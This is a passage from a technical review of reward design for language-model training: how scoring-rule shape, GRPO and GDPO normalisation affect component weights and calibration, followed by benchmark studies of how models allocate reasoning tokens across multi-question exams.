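The log-trained and Brier-trained models improved by almost the same amount overall. The log-trained model's forecasts were steadier, while the Brier-trained model's contained more information. This difference matters in practice because averaging several responses removes noise but can't add information. Taking the median of five responses lowered the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

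Most of these results come from a single training run per score, so some differences may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated two of the five conditions, log and Brier, with three random seeds each. This time the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and ranking accuracy was the same for both. The log-trained models were again better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst of the three had a larger error than the best Brier-trained model. The Brier-trained models again had more information and more noise, which fits with the equal ranking accuracy.

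The five models did not all do best on the score they were trained with, as they should have if a score's shape worked just like a set of weights. The log-trained model had the best log score, and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score in the original runs. But the Brier-trained model also did best on the spherical and Beta(8,8) scores, and the log-trained model did best on Beta(2,8). The Beta(8,8) model came last on its own score, and it also came last when judged on single responses and on medians of five. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models did best on their own scores when judged on single responses.

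Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, found a similar mismatch when they trained models to predict how well other models would score. They could often predict a quadratic or spherical score better by training on the log score and converting the prediction afterwards.

The experiment also varied more than shape. All five conditions used the same learning rate, but near a probability of 30% the log score has more than twice the curvature of the Brier score, so the same small error has a larger effect on the reward. Tuning the learning rate separately for each score might have changed the order. The log score was also slightly altered, because the researchers treated every probability below 0.1% as 0.1% to avoid extreme penalties. The model therefore had no reason to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million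 chance. (Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, caution that a log score with a floor on the probabilities may no longer be exactly proper.)

### Fitting the score to a later calculation

A designer who knows how people will use the probabilities can choose the weight function to match. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* for a common method of estimating a treatment's effect when the treatment wasn't randomized. The method estimates each patient's probability of receiving the treatment and counts each treated patient 1/probability times, so that treated patients who were unlikely to receive it stand in for similar patients who didn't.

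Errors in small probabilities matter most in this calculation. A treated patient whose true probability was 2% should count as 50 people, but counts as 100 if the model estimates 1%. An error of the same size at 50%, such as an estimate of 49%, changes the count only from 2 to 2.04.

Plaud and colleagues first prove an upper limit on the squared error of the estimated effect. Apart from constants, the limit is the average over patients of

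(p/q − 1)² + p(1/q − 1/p)²,

plus the same two terms with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q. The first term limits the bias of the estimated effect and the second limits its variance. They then calculate the curvature of this expression at q = p and use it as the weight function:

w(p) = 2/p² + 2/p³ + 2/(1 − p)² + 2/(1 − p)³.

Integrating w as in the household example gives the new score. It has about 42,000 times as much weight at 1% as at 50%, compared with 25 times for the log score.

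Such a steep score can make training unstable. A neural network usually produces an unrestricted number z and converts it to a probability with a standard S-shaped function. With the new score, the corrections to z then grow roughly as 1/p² when p is small. Plaud and colleagues replace the S-shaped function with one whose slope is 1/w(p). This slope cancels the factor w(p) from the score, so the correction is the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

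The experiments used a benchmark that combines real personal data with simulated treatments and outcomes, so the true effect is known. They covered 32 settings with three ways of estimating the effect in each, giving 96 cases for each type of model. Training on the new score gave lower errors than training on the log score in 95 of the 96 cases with a neural network and in 62 with gradient-boosted trees. The gains were largest when many true probabilities were near 0 or 1, as the derivation predicts.

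The 96 cases aren't independent, since each group of three shares the same data. The new score also came with a new conversion to probabilities, so the shape of the score may not account for the whole gain. The benefit is still much clearer than any in the language-model experiment, perhaps because the later calculation is very sensitive to errors that the log score penalizes only lightly.

### When the thresholds are uncertain

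Often a designer knows only roughly which decisions people will make with a forecast. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, models several groups of users, each with its own range of thresholds. The designer must distribute a fixed total weight, with at least a minimum amount everywhere so that no part of the range is ignored.

Suppose one group's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 50% and another's between 75% and 100%. The first group has a density of 2 and the second a density of 4, because the second group's range is half as wide. With a total weight of 2 and a minimum of 1, the best weights are 1.75 for the first range, 3.5 for the second and 1 in the gap between them. These weights guarantee that neither group's average loss from forecasting errors exceeds 1.14 times the model's excess training loss. The Brier score, which has a weight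 of 2 everywhere, only guarantees that neither loss exceeds 2 times the excess training loss.

In a more realistic example with three overlapping groups, Sharma's method lowers this factor from 1.75 to 1.22. The improvement in the guarantee did not carry over to trained models. Sharma fitted two simple models to 20 simulated datasets, one that could represent the true probabilities and one that couldn't. The table shows the average loss for the worst-off group, multiplied by 1,000.

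| Training score | Model can represent the truth | Model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.27 | 17.70 |
| Brier | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Average of the groups' densities | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Sharma's score | 0.30 | 16.98 |

When the model couldn't represent the truth, all three alternatives did about 4% better than the log score, but Sharma's score was no better than the Brier score. The guarantee covers every possible set of forecasts, including ones the fitted model never makes. When the model could represent the truth, the log score had the lowest loss, but the differences were within about one standard error. Buja and colleagues call the log score the efficient choice for an accurate model, because it makes the best use of limited data.

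### Extra weight on extreme winds

For a quantity such as wind speed, a designer can emphasise particular outcomes as well as particular probabilities. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained models to forecast the full probability distribution of wind speed three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations. The usual score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, sums the Brier score for the event "the wind will be no stronger than z" over every speed z.

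The usual score sums a separate component for every wind speed, all with the same weight. Wessel and colleagues raised the weight from 1 to 6 for speeds above 12.5 metres per second, a threshold that only about 2.5% of the observations exceeded. They also tried a more direct method, keeping the usual score but adding a penalty for poor calibration above that threshold.

| Model | Extra weight: calibration above 12.5 m/s | Extra weight: overall calibration | Penalty: calibration above 12.5 m/s | Penalty: overall calibration |
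|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 45% better | 14% worse | 65% better | 187% worse |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | 49% better | 10% better | 2% better | 16% worse |
| Neural network that generates samples | 49% better | 1% better | 57% better | 42% worse |

The 187% is large because the linear model's overall calibration error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, that error grew by less than the error for strong winds shrank. Still, the penalty raised the model's overall score by almost 5% (lower is better), while the extra weight raised it by only 0.1%. The extra weight barely reduced overall accuracy for any of the models. It also barely improved accuracy in strong winds, improving the weighted part of the score by less than 0.5%.

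Strong winds are rare and contribute little to the usual score, so calibration for them can change a lot while overall accuracy barely changes. Wessel and colleagues trained each neural network 100 times with that score. The resulting versions had nearly the same overall accuracy, but their calibration for strong winds varied widely, purely because of randomness in training. Giving strong winds extra weight in the score greatly reduced this variation.

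### Where shape stops acting like a weight

Wessel and colleagues' extra weight always applies to the same wind speeds, whereas the weight that comes from a score's shape depends on the model's current forecast. In the example with two valleys, the log score was equivalent to a weight of 1.73 on the first valley, but the equivalent weight would have been different for a model that made different forecasts. Changing the shape also can't direct a model's effort to elections instead of floods unless their probabilities differ.

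A weight that depends on the forecast can also prevent a model from correcting a large mistake. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50% and the model forecasts 5%. Beta(8,8) has its greatest weight at 50%, but its weight at 5% is less than a ten-thousandth of what it would be under a Brier score with the same total weight. Raising the forecast slightly therefore barely improves the expected score, even though raising it to 50% would improve it a lot. If all eight of a language model's responses give probabilities near 5%, their scores are nearly identical, which leaves almost no basis for training to favor one over another.

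This could be one reason the Beta(8,8) model did so badly on its own score, though Turtel and colleagues did not test this explanation. For an ordinary neural network, a matched conversion like Plaud and colleagues' would solve the problem by making the correction depend only on the difference between the forecast and the outcome, but a language model that writes its probability as text has no such conversion to adjust.

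## When the weights in the formula are not the weights in training

In ordinary gradient descent, a component's weight multiplies its contribution to every training step. Many methods for training language models also rescale the total score by how much it varies among several responses to the same question. A component's actual influence on training then depends on how much its own score varies across those responses, as well as on its weight in the formula. If the component scores a forecast, the rescaling can also make an honest report score worse than a dishonest one.

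### From a total to an advantage

The best-known of these methods is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several responses to one question, and a program scores each response on every component and adds up the weighted scores. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average total from the response's total and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

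Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics question. Each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a brevity score of 0.9 if it is short and 0.7 if it is long. Both components have a weight of 1.

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Total | Total minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| Right, long | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
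| Wrong, short | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −1.18 |

The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity. With weights w and standard deviations σ, the variance of the total is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2ρw₁w₂σ₁σ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the two components within the group. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proves that this identity is exact for every group, however small. Here ρ is zero, so correctness contributes 0.25 and brevity 0.01, a ratio of 25 to 1 despite the equal weights. Brevity would need a weight of 5 to contribute as much as correctness. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured an imbalance of this kind, in which one of two rewards dominated the gradient by about a factor of ten.

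The ratio changes from one question to the next. If all four answers are right, correctness doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing, whatever its weight. The totals differ only by 0.2 for brevity, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of 1 and −1. Cutting the weight on brevity to 0.01 would leave these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the difference. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same effect when only a secondary reward varies.

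Brevity therefore has the most influence on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, all four are wrong in 81% of groups, and in those groups brevity alone determines the advantages.

### Standardising each component first

In *GDPO* (January 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues proposed reversing the order. Their method standardises each component within the group, then applies the weights and adds the results. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow as the designer adds components.

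One motive for GDPO was to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes/no components, and the first satisfies neither. GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the second satisfies one component or both, that is, whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large when the second satisfies both.

The change also alters what the weights mean. In the example with four answers, each standardised component is 1 or −1, so the sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and a short wrong answer now ties with a long right one. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect gives each component a weight of w/σ on each question. A point of brevity therefore counts five times as much as a point of correctness here. That suits a designer who wants each component to have a fixed share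 of influence, but not one who wants the highest weighted total.

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must request the right function with the right arguments. Each response scored between −3 and 3 points for correctness and 0 or 1 for following the required format. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 4,000 examples, with four responses to each question. The table gives averages over five runs.

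| Training method | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: correct format | 3B model: accuracy | 3B model: correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did modestly better than GRPO in every column. Removing the division from GRPO left accuracy almost unchanged, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The scale of the rewards may also have contributed, because correctness has six times the range of format. The division gives full-sized advantages even to a group whose responses differ only in format, but without it those advantages are small compared with the ones that correctness produces in other groups. If scale is the reason, a higher weight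 on format might have helped, but the experiment didn't include one.

An independent comparison is less favourable to GDPO. Olaleye and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model on a similar task and measured its average correctness on new questions, scored from 0 to 1. With two rewards, GRPO scored 0.479 and GDPO 0.474. With three, GDPO scored 0.446 and GRPO 0.397, though GRPO's results varied widely between runs. With four, both scored about 0.52.

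### Changing only the weights

Liu and colleagues also trained models on mathematics problems with two rewards of very different difficulty. A right answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. Under both methods, a 1.5B model learned to stay within the length limit almost every time within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy temporarily fell.

They then tried to shift a 7B model's priorities by reducing the weight on length. Before training, 86% of its responses to AIME, a hard mathematics competition, exceeded the length limit. Training with equal weights reduced this to 2.1% under GRPO and 0.2% under GDPO. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed these rates by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Responses over the limit became clearly more common only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

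For GRPO, this partly follows from the arithmetic above, since the weight has no effect in groups where only length varies. GDPO does apply the weight in those groups, so there must be another reason. Liu and colleagues point to the difference in difficulty between the rewards. If a model can earn the length reward easily, half the reward may still be enough to make it keep responses short.

Changing the rule had a larger effect than changing the weight. When only right answers could earn the length reward, the results on AIME were as follows.

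| Method | Accuracy, separate rewards | Accuracy, length reward only if right | Over the limit, separate rewards | Over the limit, length reward only if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The untrained model's accuracy was 55.4%, so only GDPO with the new rule improved on it. The weight also became a more reliable control, since reducing it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses. But the two rewards were no longer separate components, because the value of a short response depended on whether the answer was right.

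### Less weight on what the model has mastered

A component can keep influencing training even when there is little left to gain from it. If 95% of responses already follow the required format, an occasional failure still makes the format score vary within a group, and GDPO scales that variation up to full size.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of such components. Let s be a component's average score in the current batch, as a fraction of the range from its lowest possible score to its highest. Their method, SA-MRPO, uses GDPO's standardised components but replaces each weight w with

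w(1 − s)^γ,

where γ controls the strength of the adjustment. If format has reached 90% of its range and correctness 40%, equal weights become 0.1 and 0.6 at γ = 1. At γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, but it had more responses over the length limit in 10 of them. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model for correctness and brevity with several methods, including *DVAO* (2026), which adjusts the weights according to each reward's variance, and SAW, which also uses variability. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

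| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is only slightly larger than the variation between its own training runs, with only two or three runs per method. Both methods produced far longer responses than GDPO, so part of their advantage in accuracy may come from shortening responses less. GRPO did worse than either at a similar length.

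The adjustment also assumes that a component could reach its highest possible score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, and it usually is false for forecasts. Under a negative Brier score between −1 and 0, a perfect forecaster averages −0.25 on fair coin flips and −0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. At γ = 1, the coin component would keep more than five times the weight of the other, although neither forecast could improve.

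### Correlated components

Components add more to the variance of the total when they rise and fall together. Suppose that in the example with four answers, the two right ones are short and the two wrong ones are long. Correctness and brevity then have a correlation of 1, and the variance of the total rises from 0.26 to 0.36. If we divide the shared term equally between the two components, brevity's share of the variance rises from 4% to 17%, although its weight and spread haven't changed.

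Olaleye and colleagues' method, WAS-PO, tries to remove this double counting. It transforms the standardised components into uncorrelated ones that stay as close as possible to the originals, and applies the weights to those. But the transformation can give an original component a negative weight. With two components of weights a and b, where a is larger, the lighter one becomes negative when

ρ > 2ab/(a² + b²).

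For weights of 1 and 0.3, the second applied weight becomes negative at correlations above 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the method applies weights of 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalizes the second component.

This happened in an experiment on school mathematics. Right answers earned a reward with weight 1, and right answers in the requested format earned another with weight 0.3. The two rewards were almost identical at first, so a right answer in the wrong format received the largest advantage. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising. Under GDPO, both the format reward and accuracy rose.

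On tool calling with three rewards, WAS-PO's training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's, and it was higher in all seven pairs of runs. Its accuracy on new questions was slightly lower, 0.438 against 0.446, but the difference is small enough to be chance. With four rewards, its accuracy on new questions was about 0.03 lower in the two pairs that Olaleye and colleagues tested. They don't recommend the method for improving accuracy on new questions. They suggest merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, which would avoid the negative weight.

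### How dividing by the spread undoes properness

So far the division has changed only the balance between components. When a component scores a forecast, the division can also change which forecast is best.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.18 and a model gives two forecasts, 0.1 and 0.2. Both receive a negative Brier score based on the same outcome.

| Outcome | Chance | Score for 0.1 | Score for 0.2 | Advantage of 0.1 | Advantage of 0.2 |
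|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 18% | −0.81 | −0.64 | −1 | 1 |
| It doesn't happen | 82% | −0.01 | −0.04 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.154 | −0.148 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

The Brier score favours 0.2, which is closer to the truth, because that forecast gains 0.17 when the event happens and loses only 0.03 when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, so only their frequencies matter, and training favours 0.1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

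Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose all the forecasts in a group are close to q and the true chance is p. If the event happens, the score rises with the forecast at a rate of (1 − q)G″(q), where G″ is the curvature. If it doesn't happen, the score falls at a rate of qG″(q). Without the division, the average slope is

p(1 − q)G″(q) − (1 − p)qG″(q) = (p − q)G″(q),

which is zero at the honest forecast, q = p. The spread of the scores is proportional to the same two rates. Dividing by it leaves slopes of 1 and −1, apart from a common factor, and an average slope of

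p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Both the curvature and the current forecast have disappeared. With any smooth, strictly proper score, training pushes the forecast up if the event's probability is above 1/2 and down if it is below, so the forecasts should end up as close to 0 or 1 as the model can report.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this collapse. They simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a minimal model with the log score. GRPO pushed its forecasts to the allowed limits, 0.01 in categories with a true probability below 50% and 0.99 in those above. Without the division, the forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated. They found the same contrast when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell.

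Subtracting the group's average does not cause this harm. Ye and colleagues prove that for a group of G forecasts, the subtraction only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G. They also extend the analysis of the division to questions with more than two outcomes, where it has the same effect as dividing each outcome's probability by the spread of scores under that outcome. This can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift it towards the wrong outcome.

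In their AlphaBet experiments, published in October 2026, they tested this on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched a news archive before forecasting events from the betting site Polymarket. They trained it with a Brier reward and with a log reward, each with and without the division, and tested it on 230 later events. The table shows their results beside those of Bereket and Leskovec. Lower values are better throughout. AlphaBet's Brier score adds the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

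| Experiment | Measure | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions, log reward | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Gene experiments, log reward | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| AlphaBet, Brier reward | Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| AlphaBet, log reward | Brier score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made its probabilities worse. Part of the gap under the Brier reward comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. Out of 3,188 forecasts, 121 were unusable with the division and 3 without it. Under the log reward the numbers were 10 and 13, so bad formatting can't explain that gap. When Ye and colleagues compared only usable forecasts, removing the division still significantly improved the scores under both rewards.

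The division did not significantly change how often the model's most likely outcome was correct. Bereket and Leskovec also found almost no difference in accuracy when they counted forecasts above 50% as "yes". A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss the damage.

GDPO divides each component by its spread within the group, so a forecasting component should lose its properness there too, and SA-MRPO keeps the same division. Removing it, as Turtel and colleagues did when they compared scoring rules, restores the written weights as well as properness, because the average update then follows the weighted total. The components still differ in scale, but a designer can correct for that by dividing each one by a fixed number that doesn't depend on the outcome. (When the forecast is the model's confidence in its own answer, as in the correctness-plus-Brier reward, responses in a group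 can have different outcomes, so the calculation above doesn't carry over directly.)

### Recording the effective weights

The weights in a published formula don't determine how much each component influenced training. The order of normalizing and summing matters, and developers can change it with a single setting, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as "normalize_then_sum" in TRL, a widely used training library. A designer also has to record whether the method divides by a spread, whether it measures that spread within each group or across the batch, and any adjustment that changes the weights during training.

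The most useful record is every component's score for every response, grouped by question. A log of totals is not enough. From the separate scores, the designer can calculate each component's standard deviation within each group, its correlation with the others, and how often it doesn't vary at all. Under GRPO, component i's share of the total's variance is

(wᵢ²σᵢ² + Σ wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼρᵢⱼ) / σ²,

where the sum runs over the other components and σ is the standard deviation of the total. Under GDPO, the effective weight of a point of reward is wᵢ/σᵢ for each question, before the final rescaling. Both figures change as the model learns, so a measurement from the start of training may be wrong by the end.

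Averages over a batch can't replace the scores within groups, because they also reflect differences between easy and hard questions. Olaleye and colleagues note that GDPO's effective weights depend on the correlations within groups, but they logged correlations only across whole batches.

For a forecasting component, the designer should also record the outcome and the forecasts. The program can then score the same group of forecasts under each possible outcome and compare the spreads of the scores. In the example with forecasts of 0.1 and 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.085 if the event happens and 0.015 if it doesn't. Dividing by these standard deviations gives the 18% chance the weight in training that a chance of about 4% should have.

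## Experiments on how models divide reasoning among questions in one response

In the training experiments, a component's weight in the score affects how the model's parameters change. When a trained model answers several questions in one response, its parameters stay fixed and the weights appear only as numbers in the prompt. The model has a limited number of reasoning tokens to divide among the questions.

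### The best policy when costs are unknown

Suppose an exam has four questions and the model may use 10,000 tokens.

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Chance of success | Expected points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8,000 | 50% | 0.63 |
| B | 6 | 3,000 | 80% | 1.60 |
| C | 4 | 2,000 | 90% | 1.80 |
| D | 5 | 4,000 | 60% | 0.75 |

A model that answers in order uses 8,000 tokens on A, runs out partway through B and earns 5 points on average. Skipping A and answering the other three takes 9,000 tokens and earns 11.4 points on average. This is a knapsack problem, like the choice of paid tasks in an earlier section, but the exam shows only the points, so the model has to estimate from the questions how many tokens each one needs and how likely it is to answer correctly.

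The model also has to revise those estimates as it works, counting only the tokens still needed. If it has spent 6,000 tokens on A and still has an even chance of finishing with 2,000 more, continuing would yield an expected 2.5 points per 1,000 tokens, more than any other question offers. If it is stuck, it should move on. Half a solution usually earns nothing, so the equal-return condition, which assumes diminishing returns, can be a poor guide.

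### Exams with visible point values

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models behave this way. They built exams of 5, 10 and 20 mathematics questions, with 50 question sets at each length. The prompt stated the points for each question and the shared token budget, and let the model skip questions or change their order. After the reasoning ended, a follow-up request collected the answers without using the budget. The seven models were two small DeepSeek-R1 models, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the much stronger DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

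The researchers measured effort by splitting the reasoning at labels such as "Q1:" and "Q2:" and counting the tokens after each label toward that question. If a model writes 900 tokens after "Q1:", 300 after "Q2:" and 400 after a second "Q1:", question 1 gets 1,300 tokens. The count is wrong when a model switches questions without writing a label. The researchers considered a question seriously attempted if it got at least 200 tokens or the model worked on it in at least two separate stretches.

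The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, followed by the share of questions that models seriously attempted.

| Measure | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
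| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Attempted, average of the five smaller models | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Attempted, DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 64% | 45% | 23% |
| Attempted, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 64% | 48% | 29% |

The correlation with value comes from exams with random points between 1 and 15. Even an ideal model would not reach 1, because the effort each question takes matters too. The correlation of zero for five questions is weak evidence, since a model that can attempt most of the exam has few choices to make. The 0.11 for 20 questions is stronger evidence, because the models don't attempt most of the questions. On the 20-question exams, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.23 for the five smaller models but about zero for both DeepSeek-V4 models, so the better solvers responded less to the points.

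A question's position mattered far more. Models mostly worked from the top of the exam and spent less reasoning on later questions. They spent more on hard questions, but less consistently as exams got longer. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models react to difficulty once they start a question instead of planning for it.

The researchers also asked each model every question separately, with a limit of 40,960 tokens per question, and ranked the questions by points earned per token, counting wrong answers as zero. On ten-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions that models attempted overlapped with the best-ranked ones 59% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance, and with the earliest ones 76% of the time. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when asked them separately, although a model can't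 always know in advance which questions it will fail.

A test on short computer programs gave similar results. Models had to predict each program's output with a budget of 3,000 tokens, typically enough for about three correct answers. With 20 questions and randomly assigned points, the three most valuable questions are together worth about 42 points on average, and the first three 24. Yet across four models, the correlation between effort and point value was about 0.02, while the correlation between solving order and exam order was 0.99.

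### Planning, reordering and repricing

Fan and colleagues then told the models that questions might differ in difficulty and in the tokens they required, and that they should plan how to use their tokens. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models attempted 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But the correlation between their effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so planning spread the tokens over more questions without directing them to those worth more points. DeepSeek-V4 Flash also attempted more questions, but DeepSeek-V4 Pro did not. A hint that skipping was allowed had a smaller effect.

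The next test kept the same questions but changed their order and point values. Working down the exam in order is close to the best policy when easier questions are worth more and come first. The DeepSeek-V4 models still largely followed the printed order when the hardest, least valuable questions came first, and lost 16 to 19 percentage points of the available score.

The smaller models responded more to this change in points than the correlations with effort suggest. With the hardest questions first and equal points, the correlation between their solving order and question position averaged 0.57. Making the easier questions worth more lowered it to 0.23. For Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.26 to −0.25, so the model tended to work from the end of the exam. Only the points had changed, so these models use them to some extent, at least when the points follow a clear pattern. Most of them also scored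 about as well with the hardest questions first as with the easiest first.

How much the poor division lowers accuracy depends on the length of the exam. The researchers compared the shared exam with an equal split, in which each question got a separate prompt and the same share of the budget. Models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on the shared exam with five questions, about the same with ten, and 5.0 points lower with 20, where all seven models did worse. Separate prompts also keep the questions from interfering with one another, so poor allocation may not explain all of the 5-point gap.

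### Contests with equal points

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a wider range of tasks. It has 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, with six problems per contest. Every problem is worth one point, so the benchmark tests whether models allow for how much reasoning each problem needs, not whether they respond to stated weights. The budget for each contest is either 20% or 80% of what the same model uses without a limit.

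To find out what a better division could achieve, the researchers ran each problem alone five times at each of five budget levels. They then calculated which division of the contest budget would have solved the most problems on average. This hindsight score is somewhat optimistic because it uses the highest of many success rates, some of which are high by luck. The table shows averages across the three subjects for models working without tools.

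| Model | 20% budget: solved | 20% budget: hindsight | 80% budget: solved | 80% budget: hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.99 | 3.69 | 3.30 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.57 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 | 2.82 | 2.05 | 3.33 |
| Hy-3 | 1.72 | 2.92 | 3.28 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 2.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.07 | 3.10 | 3.13 | 4.20 |

Models solved about 1.2 fewer problems per contest than they would have with the hindsight division. The longer prompt probably explains little of this gap. When two models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy was on average about 1 percentage point lower than when they saw that problem alone.

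The results agree with Fan and colleagues' findings about position. Every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first, at both budgets, although the problems were in random order. With the 20% budget, the first problem took 21% to 53% of the output, compared with 17% under an equal split.

In both studies, the evidence on equal splits is mixed when exams are short. At the 80% budget, an equal split would have beaten the models' own division for three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). At 20%, an equal share could be too small to solve anything. GPT-5.5, for example, would have had 38 tokens for each mathematics problem.

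With tools, the gap to the hindsight score was smaller in 27 of 36 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 matched that score in mathematics at the 20% budget, solving 4.46 problems per contest. However, the budget in this setting counted actions such as running a program, not written reasoning. Opus had a single action for all six problems, so it had almost no budget to divide among them.

Wang and colleagues also had annotators read the records of each run. With tools and the 20% budget, models missed some problems that the hindsight division would have given part of the budget. For four of the six models, the most common reason was that they had used the budget on other problems. At 80%, the reason was more often that the model stopped after partial progress. A rule that made models try every problem once before returning to any raised programming scores for all three models tested, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's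 score rising from 2.60 to 4.10. In the other two subjects, the rule helped some models and hurt others. The researchers suggest that a quick attempt at a program gives useful feedback because the model can compile and test it, while a quick attempt at a mathematics problem reveals less.

### Committing to a plan in advance

A model may divide its tokens badly because it can't predict how many each question will need, or because it doesn't act on its predictions. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested prediction and planning separately from solving. Each model was given about 30 problems and a budget equal to half the tokens it had used to solve them all earlier. Before solving anything, it had to list the problems to attempt, their order, and the tokens for each. The researchers scored the plan against the earlier solutions, on a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 is the best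 possible plan.

Across 20 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average score was 0.10 when the token allocations were only advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. The models chose and ordered problems slightly better than chance, but badly underestimated how many tokens the problems needed. They gave 80% of the chosen problems fewer tokens than the earlier solution had used, typically by a factor of four. In a matched comparison, splitting the same token budget equally among the chosen problems raised the score under binding allocations from −0.57 to −0.13.

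The binding score may exaggerate the problem, because it assumes that a model given fewer tokens would write the same solution and fail. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta told three models their allocations and asked them to solve the problems again, accuracy rose, for example from 8.8% to 17.1% for GLM 5.1. But only 6% to 37% of the new solutions stayed within their allocations, so the models were also poor at following their own plans.

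All problems were worth one point here too, in this case deliberately, because if harder problems had been worth more, a model could have inferred their difficulty from the points.

### Training a model to ration tokens

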